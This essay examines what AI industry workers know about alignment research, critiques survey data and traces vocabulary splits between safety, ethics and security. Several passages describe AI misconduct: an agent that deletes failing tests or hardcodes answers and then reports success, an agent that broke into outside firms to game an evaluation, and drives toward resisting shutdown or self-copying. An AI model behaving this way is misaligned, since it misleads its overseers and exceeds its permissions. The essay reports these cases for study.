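# What AI industry workers know about alignment research, and how much of it reaches practice

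## Alignment research and the people who build AI

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, including both the systems in use today and future systems more capable than their makers. The field began in the 2000s with a few small institutes and grew slowly until about 2020, when companies were starting to sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most people who build AI products have never worked in the field. For them, knowing its research, sharing its researchers' worries and acting on either at work are separate matters.

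### The alignment problem

Suppose a programmer gives an AI coding agent some faulty software and tells it to make all the tests pass. The tests run the software on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The programmer wants working software, but the instruction mentions only the tests. The agent can repair the fault, but it can also delete the tests that fail, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The programmer sees only passing tests in each case. If the agent's developers trained it by rewarding passing tests, they strengthened whatever behaviour produced them, and a shortcut is often easier to find than a repair.

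The agent does this without malice. Greater ability doesn't remove the problem by itself, since a more capable agent can find more ways to pass the tests, including ways the programmer would never notice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which an AI system broke into outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the cloud-computing firm Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training.

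Developers already try to bring the trained target closer to the intended one in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant or agent. In the standard method, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. This works fairly well when the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But a model that helps run a business might propose a plan with hundreds of steps and a large amount of code. A manager could not check whether every step is legal, so their approval would show only that the plan looked lawful to them.

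Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In one approach, a second AI system searches the work for flaws, so that a person only has to decide whether each alleged flaw is real.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. An agent that books flights and an agent that proves theorems both fail if someone shuts them down halfway, so each has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it that goal.

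Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, wherever those wishes agree. It describes a goal but includes no practical procedure for working out those wishes or training a system on them.

Some of these ideas are more useful to a working engineer than others. Someone who reviews AI-written code could try a scalable-oversight method next week, but could go a whole career without needing coherent extrapolated volition. Saying that engineers "don't know alignment" therefore means little without specifying which part.

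### Alignment, AI safety and responsible AI

AI safety is the study of preventing harm from AI systems, and alignment is one part of it. Not long ago, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" referred to practical problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Responsible AI is the industry name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability in AI products.

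A bank's customer assistant can go wrong in all of these ways. If the bank tells the assistant to reduce complaints and it makes the complaint form hard to find, the bank has an alignment problem. If a fraudster gets the assistant to write convincing scam messages, that is a safety failure in the wider sense, because the assistant did what its user intended. If the assistant gives worse service to customers with foreign names, the responsible AI team handles the case.

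Alignment researchers work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), at non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The wider field of AI safety also includes government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, model-testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Product, legal and compliance teams at companies that sell or use AI do most responsible AI work, though universities do some too. Carnegie Mellon, for example, runs a Responsible AI initiative.

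The borders are partly social. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an apparent conflict between people mainly concerned with the immediate harms of AI and those more concerned with the future risks of powerful systems. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) presents a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. As a result, an engineer can complete a company's responsible AI training, reasonably conclude that this was the safety training, and never encounter the problem of the deleted tests. The word "alignment" may add to the confusion, since in many companies it means only training a model to follow instructions and preferences.

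### Who builds AI, and how many

Four groups of AI professionals matter here, and the public figures for all of them are poor.

**Frontier-lab researchers** design and train the most capable models. The available headcounts cover all staff, not just researchers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's registration filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm, estimated that Google DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026 (*How many employees work at DeepMind?*, 2026).

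That makes roughly 14,000 people at three companies, counted on dates half a year apart. The research group Epoch AI cautions that such figures are not directly comparable, because many OpenAI employees work in support roles and Google's count of AI staff may leave out people in similar roles. Researchers may also be a shrinking share of staff, since Epoch AI's analysis of job postings found that sales and related work was the top hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A few thousand researchers across the three companies is a reasonable estimate, but only a guess. Including Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs would raise the number.

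The people who build AI are a close-knit group. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the data firm Zeki (Fortune, 2026). People who move between the same few employers have probably heard the main arguments about alignment from a colleague, whether or not they were persuaded.

**Academic machine-learning researchers** publish much of the open research and teach the people everyone else hires. They probably number in the tens of thousands, though nobody appears to have counted them recently. A rough forum estimate from 2023, now only of historical interest, put the number of alignment researchers at 300 and machine-learning researchers at 100,000 or more. It counted universities and companies together, and the firmest number behind it was the 30,000 people who attended a single conference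 in 2021.

**Engineers who build products on other companies' models** are by far the largest group. They usually pay to use a model over the internet and write the software around it. Most have no say in how the developer trained the model, but they decide what instructions it receives, which files and payment systems it can access, what tests it must pass and when a person has to approve its actions. The closest available proxy for their number is the user count of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than three times as many as at the start of the year, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Many of those users write ordinary software with no AI in it, and plenty of engineers who build on AI models use other tools. The true number could therefore be well above or below 1.6 million, but it is probably at least in the hundreds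 of thousands.

**Dedicated safety staff** are the smallest group and the most carefully counted. A September 2025 estimate put them at about 620 full-time equivalents (with part-time jobs combined into full-time ones) at 68 active technical organisations, and about 490 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. The total was about 1,100, compared with about 400 in 2022, of whom 300 did technical work.

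The estimate is less precise than it looks, because it rests largely on what organisations' websites disclose and covers only people at organisations with a visible safety programme. It misses many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who do such work under another label. It included 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center put the number at about 18. It also overcounts in places, since some of the policy institutes on the list spend much of their time on broader questions of ethics and society. The total has surely risen since. Organisers of research fellowships in AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026, although not all of them will find work in the field or stay in it.

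The groups overlap. An alignment researcher at Anthropic, for example, is both a lab researcher and a member of safety staff. But the difference in scale would remain large after any plausible correction. If only a quarter of Codex's weekly users were building AI products, and the safety field had doubled in size since the 2025 count, there would still be about 180 such engineers for every person working on safety full-time. Very few product teams can have their own specialist, so alignment research has to reach ordinary products mostly through people whose main job is something else, or through the models and tools they pay to use.

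### Three gaps between research and work

A worker who doesn't use alignment research may not know it (a *knowledge gap*), may know it but not share the researchers' worries (a *belief gap*), or may share those worries but not act on them at work (a *practice gap*).

An engineer at an insurance company might build a claims assistant on a rented model. She tests it for wrong answers and leaks of personal data, then chooses the version that closes the largest share of claims without human help. She has never read about systems that score well on a measure while defeating its purpose, and it hasn't occurred to her that the winning version might close claims by wearing customers down. This is a knowledge gap, and an afternoon's reading might well change her tests.

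A professor of machine learning may have read the papers on instrumental convergence and be able to state the thesis accurately, yet think it describes idealised agents and reveals little about language models. An introductory course would teach him nothing new, but a good experiment on a real model might change his mind. He might also be right, so a belief gap, unlike a knowledge gap, is not necessarily a fault to correct. Leading figures in the industry are divided in the same way. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could wipe out humanity unless labs and governments guide its development carefully, while leading investors in OpenAI consider such fears misplaced. Each camp has very likely heard the other's case.

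The gap between knowing alignment research and applying it is clearest inside frontier labs. For example, a post-training engineer might know the research, find it worrying, and think the next model needs another month of tests for deceptive behaviour. But she does not set the launch date, and a competitor is about to release its own model, so she signs off on the release.

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Axios reported that he compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that people must coordinate to slow down. In the letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), the signatories state that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Gao has both information and conviction, but what he asks for is beyond the power of any single employee,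 and probably of any single company.

A lack of information explains only some of these cases. Scholars of science communication use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people disagree with experts mainly because they know less. That assumption fits the insurance engineer, but a course on alignment research would not change the professor's opinion, and the post-training engineer could teach the course herself. The authority to delay a launch might help her, as might protection if she objects in public, but neither would help a colleague who sees nothing to object to. Persuasion can also be insufficient. A lecture on human extinction might convince the insurance engineer that the danger is grave without showing her what to change in a claims assistant.

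The gaps don't have to close in order, because practice can improve without any change in knowledge or belief. If the company that supplies the model builds a check for gamed measures into its standard testing tools, the insurance engineer may run it just because the release process requires it.

Researchers cannot find out what AI workers know about alignment research by asking only what their teams do. An engineer who says her team doesn't test for misaligned behaviour may never have heard of such tests, may think them pointless, or may have asked for them and been overruled, and her answer would be the same in each case.

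## How much AI professionals know about alignment research

Few people have asked AI professionals what they know about alignment research, rather than what their teams do, although this would show who has a knowledge gap. Severin Field (2025) made the most direct attempt in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking people how well they knew particular ideas in alignment research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The answers suggest that most academic machine learning researchers know at least a little about the alignment problem, but that most don't know the more specialised ideas. They reveal almost nothing about the engineers who build AI products.

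### Eight terms and 111 answers

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents needed at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job, or one peer-reviewed paper. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the ERA fellowship, a Cambridge AI safety programme that also supported the survey. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were safety researchers and 8% did something else.

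Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms, four from alignment research and four from mainstream machine learning, on a five-point scale: "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well". Among the mainstream terms, "machine learning algorithms" is close to the name of the whole subject, and logistic regression is a basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. A Markov random field is a model of many variables in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. A program might use one to guess what a pixel shows from the pixels around it.

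Field took the alignment terms from two literature reviews and the machine-learning terms from Stanford courses, then labelled each term by how specialised it is. The table gives the share of people who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it, which were the two lowest answers.

| Term | Label | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Widely known | 33% | 30% |
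| Scalable oversight | Field-specific | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Field-specific | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Highly specialised | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Widely known | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Widely known | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Field-specific | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Highly specialised | 41% | 44% |

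A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Another 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 23% for scalable oversight, 21% for instrumental convergence and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition. The remaining 15% to 20% for each term knew a little.

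### The 21% figure

Field writes in the survey's abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That claim has circulated but is wrong, because the 21% in the results section is the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

The abstract's figure for the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence cannot be right. Field reports that 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it and must have heard of it. The true share must be higher than 37%, because some of the 63% recognised the name but knew nothing more. Field combined the two lowest answers into one percentage, so the published figures don't show how much higher. The discussion section makes the same mistake about coherent extrapolated volition, giving 8% as the share who had heard of it when 23% knew at least a little about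 it.

The error has since spread beyond the paper's readers. The description of *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Right Questions, begins with the claim that only 21% of the experts "had ever heard of" instrumental convergence.

By the correct figures, about a fifth of experts know the idea fairly well, some know a little, and an unknown number half-remember the name from a talk or a social-media argument. The mistaken claim that four in five had never come across the idea makes publicity look like the obvious remedy. But someone who half-remembers the name may already have a low opinion of the idea, and merely mentioning it again won't help.

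### Are the two lists equally hard?

Field concludes that the average respondent was considerably more familiar with machine learning than with AI safety. On average, 58% of respondents were unfamiliar with a given alignment term, compared with about 22% for a given machine-learning term.

Some of that difference comes from the choice of terms. Two of the four machine-learning terms are labelled "widely known", and a person could hardly qualify for the survey without knowing them. Only one alignment term has that label. The gap remains when terms with the same label are compared, which is fairer. Among the widely known terms, the alignment problem was unfamiliar to 33% of respondents, and each machine-learning term to at most 2%. Among the highly specialised terms, coherent extrapolated volition was unfamiliar to 77% and Markov random fields to 41%. The gap is narrowest among the field-specific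 terms, where 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, 15 to 20 points fewer than for scalable oversight and instrumental convergence.

Terms that share a label can differ in how hard or useful they are. Almost anyone who trains a neural network is doing a form of empirical risk minimization, whether or not they use the name. Yet 43% of these experts barely recognised the term or didn't know it. The share was 26% among academics, so it must have been around 60% or more among everyone else. Many people who train models for a living evidently don't know the textbook term for what they do, and they can train models well without it.

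Coherent extrapolated volition is different because it has no everyday practice behind it. Anyone who cares about safer products should be less troubled by the 77% who were unfamiliar with it than by the 58% who were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which has methods a team could try. Combining the four terms into a single "alignment literacy" score would hide this difference.

The comparison also lacks a third list from another specialised branch of AI. A researcher who works on image recognition may reasonably know little about the mathematics of privacy or the control of robot arms. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy making a similar point, that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch of the subject, which doesn't make them experts in AI safety. If 60% of the same respondents had been unfamiliar with a central idea in privacy research, the figure for instrumental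 convergence would look ordinary. The survey shows that many experts don't know these terms, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether alignment is more obscure than other specialities.

### Recognising a term and understanding it

All of these figures are self-ratings of knowledge. Field did not ask respondents to define a term or apply it to a case, so a modest expert and someone who had only skimmed headlines could both tick "Know a fair amount".

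The term "alignment problem" is especially easy to misread because many companies use "alignment" in a narrower sense. An engineer who has spent a year training a model to follow instructions could honestly answer "Know it well" without having considered why an agent might resist shutdown. The 47% who chose one of the top two answers probably include some people like her, but there is no way to count them from the survey.

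Self-ratings can also understate how familiar people are with an idea. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation, so some respondents must have held a view close to the thesis without knowing its name. They may have got it from the research, from science fiction or from their own reasoning, and a familiarity scale can't distinguish these.

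Survey designers can check for exaggeration by including an invented term and seeing how many people claim to know it. All eight of Field's terms are real, so the survey lacks this check. A short case would test understanding better. For example, a survey could describe an insurance assistant that closes more claims each month without human help, and ask what might be going wrong. An engineer who answered that the assistant might be wearing customers down would have understood the problem, even if she had never seen a paper about it.

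### Who answered, and how few came from industry

People who care about AI safety are more likely to spend time on a survey about it. Respondents knew the subject before they began because the consent form described a survey of their "familiarity with AI and AI safety concepts". Field acknowledges that interested experts may have been more likely to respond and sceptical ones less likely. Both tendencies would probably make the sample look better informed than the profession.

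Nonresponse could have a large effect on these figures. If the 979 people who didn't answer were half as likely as the respondents to know at least a little about instrumental convergence, the share across the whole mailing list would be about 20%, compared with 37% among respondents. Nobody knows whether they were, but the data can't rule it out because nine in ten people didn't answer. Field suggests that dividing respondents by occupation may reduce the bias. This stops safety researchers from distorting the academic figures, but it can't correct for any tendency of academics interested in safety to answer more often than other academics.

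Safety researchers also raise the overall averages. Most of those in the sample came from the ERA fellowship, where they would almost certainly have encountered the main terms. About 23 of the 111 respondents (21%) knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. If all eight or so safety researchers were among them, they made up about a third of that group, and the share among the remaining respondents was about 15%.

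The industry sample is far too small to support a percentage. Taken at face value, 16% of 111 is about 18 people. If 4 of them (22%) knew a certain term, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a share from a small sample, would run from about 9% to 45%. That range contains every true share that would put the observed 22% within 1.96 standard errors. The calculation treats the 18 people as a random sample, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

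Probably fewer than 18 respondents said they worked in industry. Field gives the occupations as 66.3%, 16.3%, 9.3% and 8.1% of 111 respondents, but no whole numbers of people out of 111 produce all four percentages. They fit a total of 86 exactly, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The industry averages on the survey's belief questions also fit a group of 14, since each could come from 14 whole-number answers. The most likely explanation is that about 25 people never stated their occupation, which is consistent with only 87 reaching the final third of the survey. If 3 of 14 people knew a term, the confidence interval would run from about 8% to 48%.

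It is also unclear who these people were. The survey grouped engineers and researchers in industry under one answer. Since most of the mailing list came from NeurIPS papers, several of the 14 may have been research scientists at large companies, whose work resembles that of a university laboratory. Engineers who build a claims assistant on a rented model would rarely have published there, so few would have received the email. Field writes that industry professionals, like academics, had rarely heard of instrumental convergence or coherent extrapolated volition. That may be true of the profession, but the evidence comes from a handful of people, and the published table of percentages has no column for industry.

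### Other surveys

An older survey reached more people in industry, but with a much vaguer question. In autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of these, 524 completed at least part of the survey. A subset of 284 read a definition of AI safety and rated their familiarity with it from 0 (hearing of it for the first time) to 4 (having worked on it).

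Only 3% chose 0, and 15% chose 4. The average was 2.31 among 77 people in industry and 2.22 among 217 academics, a difference well within the margin of error. So among researchers who publish at the top conferences, those at companies seemed to know about as much as those at universities. Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may under-represent researchers who focus on products, and it excluded people who publish at neither conference.

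The 3% from 2019 and the 63% who were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence in Field's survey differ because the questions differed, not because researchers had become more ignorant. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and reliable, as well as getting them to do what their operators want. A researcher who taught an image classifier to handle blurred photographs could reasonably claim to have worked on AI safety. Most of the 97 machine-learning researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had also heard of AI safety. Recognition is high for broad terms and falls quickly as they become more specific, so AI professionals' familiarity with "AI safety" is weak evidence that they know about alignment research.

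More recent surveys reach working developers but cover other topics. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, came closest to the engineers who build on other people's models. They interviewed 16 practitioners, surveyed another 86, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 reported incidents. The developers were generally well aware that a model can leak data or give biased answers, but they often did too little about it, particularly when choosing a model.

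The study by Gao and colleagues is useful evidence about product failures. They deliberately limited it to immediate technical harms, leaving out existential risks. Their definition of a failure includes unintended behaviour, so it could cover a coding agent that deletes the tests it was meant to pass. But a developer may have seen an agent do this without knowing that researchers study why it happens and how to detect it, so high awareness of failures doesn't show that developers know about alignment research.

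Larger surveys have the same limitation. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) draws on a July 2025 survey of Microsoft developers about how they view their work, where they want help from AI and what they prioritise in responsible AI. The survey went to 8,000 developers and 860 responded, a rate of about 11%, which is close to Field's but with nearly eight times as many answers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest survey of its kind. They designed it to measure attitudes, and a person can have a firm attitude to a risk without having read any research on it.

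*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI since the studies of 2019 to 2022. However, a developer can learn about fairness and transparency at work without encountering scalable oversight.

### Where no good data exist

There appears to be no usable measurement of how many engineers who build products on other companies' models know even the basic terms of alignment research. An estimate for this group would be the most useful one for anyone planning a course. It is plausible that an engineer at an insurance company has never read about gamed measures, but nobody can say whether that is true of a third of her profession or nine-tenths of it.

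None of these surveys gives separate figures for what employees of frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind know about alignment either. People there are probably more familiar with it, since many alignment researchers work in the same buildings, but the labs' sales staff and infrastructure engineers may know no more than their counterparts elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether familiarity with alignment research has changed over time. Field's results date from February 2025, and no one seems to have asked a comparable group about the same eight terms since. Coding agents have spread quickly in the meantime, and many more engineers have probably seen one take a shortcut. That might have led some of them to read the research, or it might equally have taught them to watch for shortcuts and carry on working.

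A fairly small study could produce better figures. About 100 randomly chosen engineers would be enough to estimate a share to within 10 percentage points, and 860, the number who answered at Microsoft, would narrow that to about 3. Getting a random sample is harder, because engineers with no interest in alignment are the most likely to ignore the email. A company could avoid this problem by adding two or three short cases to a survey that its developers already answer for other reasons, so that the subject line doesn't mention alignment.

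## Why the vocabulary of alignment is hard to follow outside the field

An engineer looking for research on coding agents that delete failing tests has to know that researchers call this behaviour "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or "misalignment". Her colleagues would call it a bug or pass it to the security team.

### What "alignment" means, and to whom

In product teams, aligning a model usually means post-training it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post, uses the word this way when discussing today's models, but "alignment" in its title refers to the harder problem of aligning superhuman ones.

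Other people use "alignment" only for the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *PSA*, Nguyen and peterbarnett (June 2026) wrote that almost nobody works directly on this problem. They listed the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some people at universities or working alone. They wrote that most of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, policy, or "control", which means limiting the harm a system could do even if it is misaligned. They didn't mean this as a complaint, since neither of them works on alignment in this sense, and they later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

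In the replies to *PSA*, commenters mostly argued about what counts as alignment work. One included research on supervision, honesty and reward hacking in today's models, and estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. This commenter wrote that leaving out such incremental work would be "a definitional stretch". Another guessed that the short list excluded it because methods that work on current systems may reveal little about superintelligent ones, and because people who set out to align current systems will drift towards methods that depend on the model being weak.

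Someone else asked whether the post meant techniques that work at any level of capability, or only techniques good enough for the earliest superintelligent systems, which might be much easier to find. The same person pointed out that an AI that "follows human instructions" may not be "aligned with human values". For example, an AI could follow instructions while wanting to fill the world with paperclips, as long as it never acted on the wish.

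All of these people follow the subject closely, but they could not agree on what the post had counted. Depending on the definition, the people who "work on alignment" are a handful of teams, a few hundred researchers, or every post-training engineer in the industry. A newcomer who reads that alignment is neglected and then sees a dozen job advertisements for alignment engineers has good reason to be confused.

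### Terms from philosophy and online forums

In his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described two ways of thinking about AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems. They look for a problem that already does damage, or a small one that seems likely to grow, and study it with experiments. People who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and reason about them with thought experiments, often without knowing how anyone would build such systems.

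The engineering and philosophy approaches both imply that badly chosen objectives are a serious problem, but for different reasons. An engineer might believe this because of a recommendation system that maximizes clicks at its users' expense, and a philosopher because of the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers tended to think the philosophers were confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers tended to think most engineering work was irrelevant to long-term safety. He believed machine-learning researchers underrated the philosophy approach, because larger models had repeatedly gained abilities that smaller ones gave no sign of, and anyone who looked only at current systems would keep being surprised. But he also thought experimental findings carried over to new systems more than the philosophers expected.

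Much of the field's vocabulary comes from its philosophical side. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the AI safety tradition to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky set out coherent extrapolated volition in a 2004 paper for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit he had helped found. Readers later debated it on LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009.

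Instrumental convergence has a more mixed origin. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the economic theory of rational choice to argue that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear unless designers counteracted them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the general claim in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and introduced it to many more readers in *Superintelligence* (2014).

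Some of these words already mean something else to engineers, so a good engineer can know every word in both phrases and still misread them. In philosophy, an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal. In machine learning, "convergence" is the point where further training stops improving a model, which has nothing to do with agents' goals. "Extrapolation" means predicting beyond the range of the data, which statistics teachers warn students against.

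Respondents to Field's survey knew the term "scalable oversight" only slightly better than "instrumental convergence," even though machine-learning researchers introduced the first in a paper for other machine-learning researchers and the second came from philosophy. The small difference suggests that philosophical origins aren't the main barrier and that most people don't know the vocabulary because their work has never required it, but a comparison of two terms isn't conclusive.

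### Safety engineers and security teams

Engineers who design power plants, aircraft and weapons were studying safety, and had words for these problems, long before chatbots existed. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in such systems, discusses in the podcast series *Computer Says Kill* how the AI industry is redefining and shrinking the established field of safety engineering.

In English, "safety" usually covers harm in general, while "security" implies an opponent, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains. The distinction became more politically important in February 2025, when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) worried that a narrow, security-centred definition of safety could leave out problems such as bias. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*,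 for both. If the English words caused the friction between safety and security professionals, there should be less friction among those who speak Chinese, which could be tested.

The meaning of "AI safety" has also shifted. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), the term originally meant the long-term alignment and control of general AI, and now also includes protection against malicious users. ITPro Today's history describes the opposite shift, from concerns about self-driving cars to fears of doomsday. Each account is probably right about a different community. The loose usage has some advantages, because people can cooperate under the same word even if they interpret it differently. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* gives the example of a White House executive order on AI in which "safety" seemed to cover everything from civil rights to biosecurity.

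By autumn 2026 cooperation between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities had become difficult. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, a report for TIME, describes them clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. They also interpreted the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents differently. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, AI safety people largely saw it as a crisis for alignment that was likely to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while security practitioners largely saw it as the result of a company skipping basic precautions.

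In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne as saying that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and also quoted there, listed familiar remedies such as monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and watching for odd behaviour. The same month, after senators in Washington heard a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others, Lee (2026) complained in *Secure What Is Already Here* that nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response had been in the room.

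Some of this is a dispute about facts, which a shared glossary would not settle. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" a frontier model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the best models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist essentially only in data centres. The two men understood each other but disagreed about what hardware a runaway model would need. Tait's answer applies better to today's largest models than to the smaller ones that may later match their abilities.

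Confusion over words matters more in everyday work. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, by the founder of an Australian AI security company, describes two meanings of "AI security". AI safety researchers use the term to mean protecting people from powerful and possibly misaligned systems, while security professionals use it to mean protecting their employer from data breaches, compliance failures and bad publicity. The post is weak evidence, since its author sells a course to the people it describes and LessWrong's filter rejected the post as machine-written. Its account is still plausible, because a security team's budget usually depends on the employer's risks.

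### AI safety and AI ethics

The division between AI safety and AI ethics is older. To measure it, Roytburg and Miller searched about 102,000 works from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to discard false matches and kept 6,442 papers. In the resulting network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Only 609 papers, fewer than one in ten, matched keywords from both lists, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps.

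The camps are less separate than they appear from those figures. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used keywords from both lists. The method also sorts people by their vocabulary, so it can't show whether the two camps study different problems or similar ones under different names. Roytburg and Miller think there is some duplication. They pair "transparency" in ethics with "interpretability" in safety, since both deal with models whose workings nobody can see.

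The difference in vocabulary also reflects a real disagreement between safety and ethics researchers. Suppose a hospital's scheduling model gives the longest waits to patients who rarely complain. A safety researcher would probably ask whether the hospital had rewarded the model for reducing complaints when it wanted short waits. An ethics researcher would ask who chose that measure, and why the patients it hurt had no say. Correcting the measure would resolve the safety researcher's concern, but the ethics researcher would still ask who chose it and why those patients weren't consulted.

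Roytburg and Miller also describe each side's criticisms of the other. Critics of AI safety argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Critics of AI ethics argue that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too general for an engineer to build into a model.

The sides also differ over what counts as evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to place less value on studies with human participants, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. Participants were recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so the wider field may be more divided than the sample. The paper also cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of how safety and ethics researchers deal with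 each other, which ranges from open confrontation, through ignoring each other and working separately in parallel, to critical attempts to connect the two communities.

### The deleted tests, described three ways

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by rewarding it when tests pass, and the agent then works on a company's billing software. Three of the 40 tests fail because the software mishandles leap years. The agent deletes those three tests and reports that every test passes.

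An engineer's bug report might read: "Agent removed three failing leap-year tests instead of fixing the date code. Expected 40 of 40 passing, got 37 of 37." The report is specific, anyone can reproduce the fault, and one person is responsible for closing it. By the afternoon the team has restored the tests, fixed the date code and told the agent never to delete a test.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, takes a similar view of AI safety in general. 商傳媒's *AI安全承諾成挑戰 產業巨頭對風險認知現分歧* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that he treats models as code to debug and safety as an engineering problem to solve by finding the root cause. In the billing example, the leap-year fault comes from a line of code, but the agent's habit of cheating comes from training, which adjusted a vast number of values inside the model. A team that rents the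 model can't edit those values. Next week the agent might leave the tests alone and write code that recognises the three test dates and returns the expected answers. The team would open a second ticket, and nothing in either ticket would lead anyone to expect more cheating.

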